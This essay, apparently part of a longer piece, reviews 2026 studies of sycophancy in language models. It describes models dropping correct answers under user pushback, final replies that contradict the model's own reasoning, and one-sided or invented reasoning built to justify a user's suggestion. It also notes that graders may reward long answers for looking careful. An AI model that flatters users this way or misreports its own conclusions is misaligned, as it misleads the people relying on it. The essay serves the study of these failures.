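The study concludes that reasoning redirects a model's susceptibility to nudges rather than reducing it. That conclusion treats the satisfaction label as pressure, but the label is also evidence about the product, whereas preselection tells a shopper almost nothing about it. An agent with no other reason to prefer one carton of milk might sensibly choose the one that customers liked, and reasoning might help it notice that. A stricter test would use a label that the agent had reason to distrust.

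### A user who pushes back

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer, or endorse a user's position, because the user wants it to. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked models a question and then had a scripted user push for a particular answer three times. They ran eight models without reasoning, and ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again at maximum effort.

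On logic puzzles where the model had to combine at least four clues to refute the user, reasoning removed the problem entirely. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in 19.2 percent of the time without reasoning and GPT-5.6 Luna 12.5 percent, and both figures fell to zero at maximum effort. (Claude's drop is smaller, about 8 points, if we count only conversations that produced a complete reply in both settings.)

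Reasoning seems to have made the models give in to the user less often by helping them solve the puzzles, not by making them firmer. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24 percent of the puzzles at the first attempt without reasoning and 98 percent with it. Across the eight models without reasoning, the user prevailed in 35.5 percent of conversations about puzzles the model could not reliably solve, but in only 3.5 percent of those about puzzles it could.

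The same researchers also tested personal choices, which have no correct answer. They measured how often a model that had not endorsed the user's plan at first did so after the user insisted. Maximum reasoning effort lowered Claude Sonnet 5's endorsements from 44.2 to 25.2 percent, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90 percent. Choosing between the playground and the library is closer to a personal choice than to a logic puzzle, so the success of reasoning on puzzles gives little assurance that a model will keep a reasoned preference when the user wants the other option.

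To apply this test to the invented example, a researcher could have the user reply, "I'd have gone for the playground." Some answers would change even without that remark, because the model picks the playground in a fifth of its reasoned answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, account for this by replaying each conversation with and without the user's line and counting only the difference as an effect of pressure. Across the eleven models they tested, the ranking when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to the ranking when the user only expressed doubt, so passing one pressure test is weak evidence that a model would pass another.

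### Reasoning that holds while the answer changes

The same pressure sometimes affects the reasoning and the answer differently. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged Qwen3-32B eight times on each question, using remarks such as "Are you sure?" and wrong suggestions. On general-knowledge questions, the model abandoned correct answers 12.0 percent of the time with reasoning on and 30.1 percent with it off. On a harder set of exam questions, the figures were 17.5 and 37.1 percent.

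When a model with reasoning turned on first switched from a correct final answer to a wrong one, its reasoning still reached the correct answer about half the time. In one case, the question asked where in the throat tonsil tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again and concluded "The answer is C", but told the user that the answer was D. It also wrote that the user's initial answer had been correct, apparently mistaking its own earlier answer for the user's.

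On the general-knowledge questions, these mismatches affected about 6 percent of initially correct answers with reasoning on (half of 12.0) and about 4 percent with it off. In about another 6 percent with reasoning on and 26 percent with it off, the reasoning or explanation also failed to support the correct answer. So reasoning mainly prevented this more ordinary kind of giving in, but left a small group of cases in which the model's final reply contradicted its own conclusion.

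Li and colleagues tried to fix those cases by treating the conclusion of the reasoning as the considered answer and having the model rewrite its reply to match. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on general knowledge and 1.7 on the exam questions. The reasoning contained both the correct option and the one the user had suggested, and the model often chose the wrong one when it rewrote its reply.

### Reasoning that supplies excuses

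Written reasoning can also make a model more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, added a wrong suggestion to a question, either as the user's own guess or as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and compared direct answers with reasoned ones in six older models. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When GPT-3.5 had a correct answer, for example, the professor's opinion changed it to the suggested wrong one 77 percent of the time without reasoning and 44 percent with it. But in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a user's guess overturned 8 percent of correct direct answers and 17 percent of correct reasoned ones.

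Feng and colleagues then read the reasoning that had ended in the suggested answer. On questions with a correct answer, the reasoning most often supported another option, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions of opinion, the reasoning was typically one-sided, listing the advantages of the suggested option and leaving out its disadvantages.

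One-sided reasoning is especially hard to detect because every sentence in it may be true. If the user in the invented example had said they liked libraries, a model might write three good points about evening opening hours, say nothing about children with nowhere to play, and choose the library. That answer looks more considered than a bare "B", but the model may only be agreeing with the user.

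The model sometimes began writing its excuses before it had settled on the suggested answer. Feng and colleagues tracked how strongly three open models favoured the suggested answer during their reasoning. In some cases the model initially favoured its own answer and drifted towards the suggestion. In others it moved away from the suggestion, usually without mentioning it in the text, which also makes the reasoning unfaithful. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found sycophantic reasoning in models that handle images as well as text. Of the five it tested, the most affected showed it in 61 percent of cases under a single round of pressure.

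### Changing for a good reason

The invented example needs a good reason to change the answer as well as a bad one, because a stubborn model that never changed its answer would pass every pressure test. Suppose the researcher tells the model that the library already stays open until ten every night, and the library's share of the reasoned answers falls from 80 to 20 percent. If the share falls only to 75 percent when a user says he would prefer the playground, the model is responding to the reason. If both remarks lower the share to 20 percent, the model is going along with the latest remark, whether or not it gives a good reason.

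Huang and Zhang point out that a simple count of changed answers does not distinguish corrections from capitulations. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) counts them separately. When its two small models were right, pushback led them to a wrong answer 42 and 43 percent of the time. When they were wrong, the same pushback led them to the right answer only 12.5 and 14 percent of the time.

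That is roughly what random switching would produce on a test with four options. A model that dropped 42 percent of its answers and picked one of the other three at random would correct 14 percent of its wrong answers. A model that checked its work when asked "Are you sure?" should do much better.

It isn't always clear which reasons are good. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, some users sounded joyful when they first pushed for a personal choice and despairing the next time. Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning off, endorsed the choice 85 percent of the time after the joyful message and 30 percent after the despairing one. The user's mood should make no difference on a logic puzzle, but a sudden change of mood may be the most relevant fact in the conversation if the user is deciding whether to do something that affects her mental health.

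### What the model does later

People often judge whether someone meant what she said by what she does next. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) similarly compares a model's stated principle with the one that governs its choices in specific scenarios. It finds that even minor changes of context can substantially alter a model's expressed preference.

In the invented example, a researcher could give the model control of the town's budget and see which project it funds. Suppose it funds the library 80 percent of the time when it reasons before acting, and the playground 70 percent of the time when it doesn't. Each answer then predicts the model's behaviour in its own setting, and neither has a better claim to be what the model really prefers. The reasoned answer would have a better claim if the model also funded the library with reasoning off, or if it funded the playground and then reversed the decision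 after reading the record of it. People sometimes correct themselves in this way after acting against their considered views.

### Why long answers look considered

Few users will run these tests. Most will see one answer, perhaps with a long explanation, and are likely to give the explanation too much credit. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies of how people judge fast and slow thinkers. In 11 of the studies, a total of 3,066 people read short descriptions of someone solving complex problems either quickly by intuition or slowly by deliberation. Some descriptions also gave the person's past accuracy as high or low.

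In *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, Dolan (2025) reports that people rated deliberate thinkers as smarter and more trustworthy than intuitive thinkers with the same stated accuracy, even when both scored 95 percent. This held in samples from France and India. When participants in one study could win money by betting on who would solve a problem, they were far more likely to bet on the deliberate thinker. The preference also persisted under time pressure and a memory task, so people don't seem to need much deliberation to form it.

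The other two studies gave ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 the same descriptions, 240 times each, and both models showed nearly the same preference, which they presumably learned from human writing. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a grader with this preference might reward an answer for looking careful. The studies did not test that directly, since the models were judging descriptions of people. De Neys also told Dolan that the results concern beliefs about good thinking, not how accurate intuition and deliberation are, and that people may judge personal decisions differently.

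A long response is a poor sign that a model will stick to its answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models were more likely to abandon an answer under challenge if their first response had been longer or more hedged. Length itself need not be the cause, since hard questions may produce both long responses and unstable answers.

The preference for deliberation could easily distort a judgment about the playground and the library. A reader who sees "A" beside three thoughtful paragraphs ending in "B" will probably take B for the considered answer before anyone has tested the two answers by rewording the question or offering a counterargument. Whoever compares them, whether a person or another model, should see the test results without knowing which answer came with the paragraphs.
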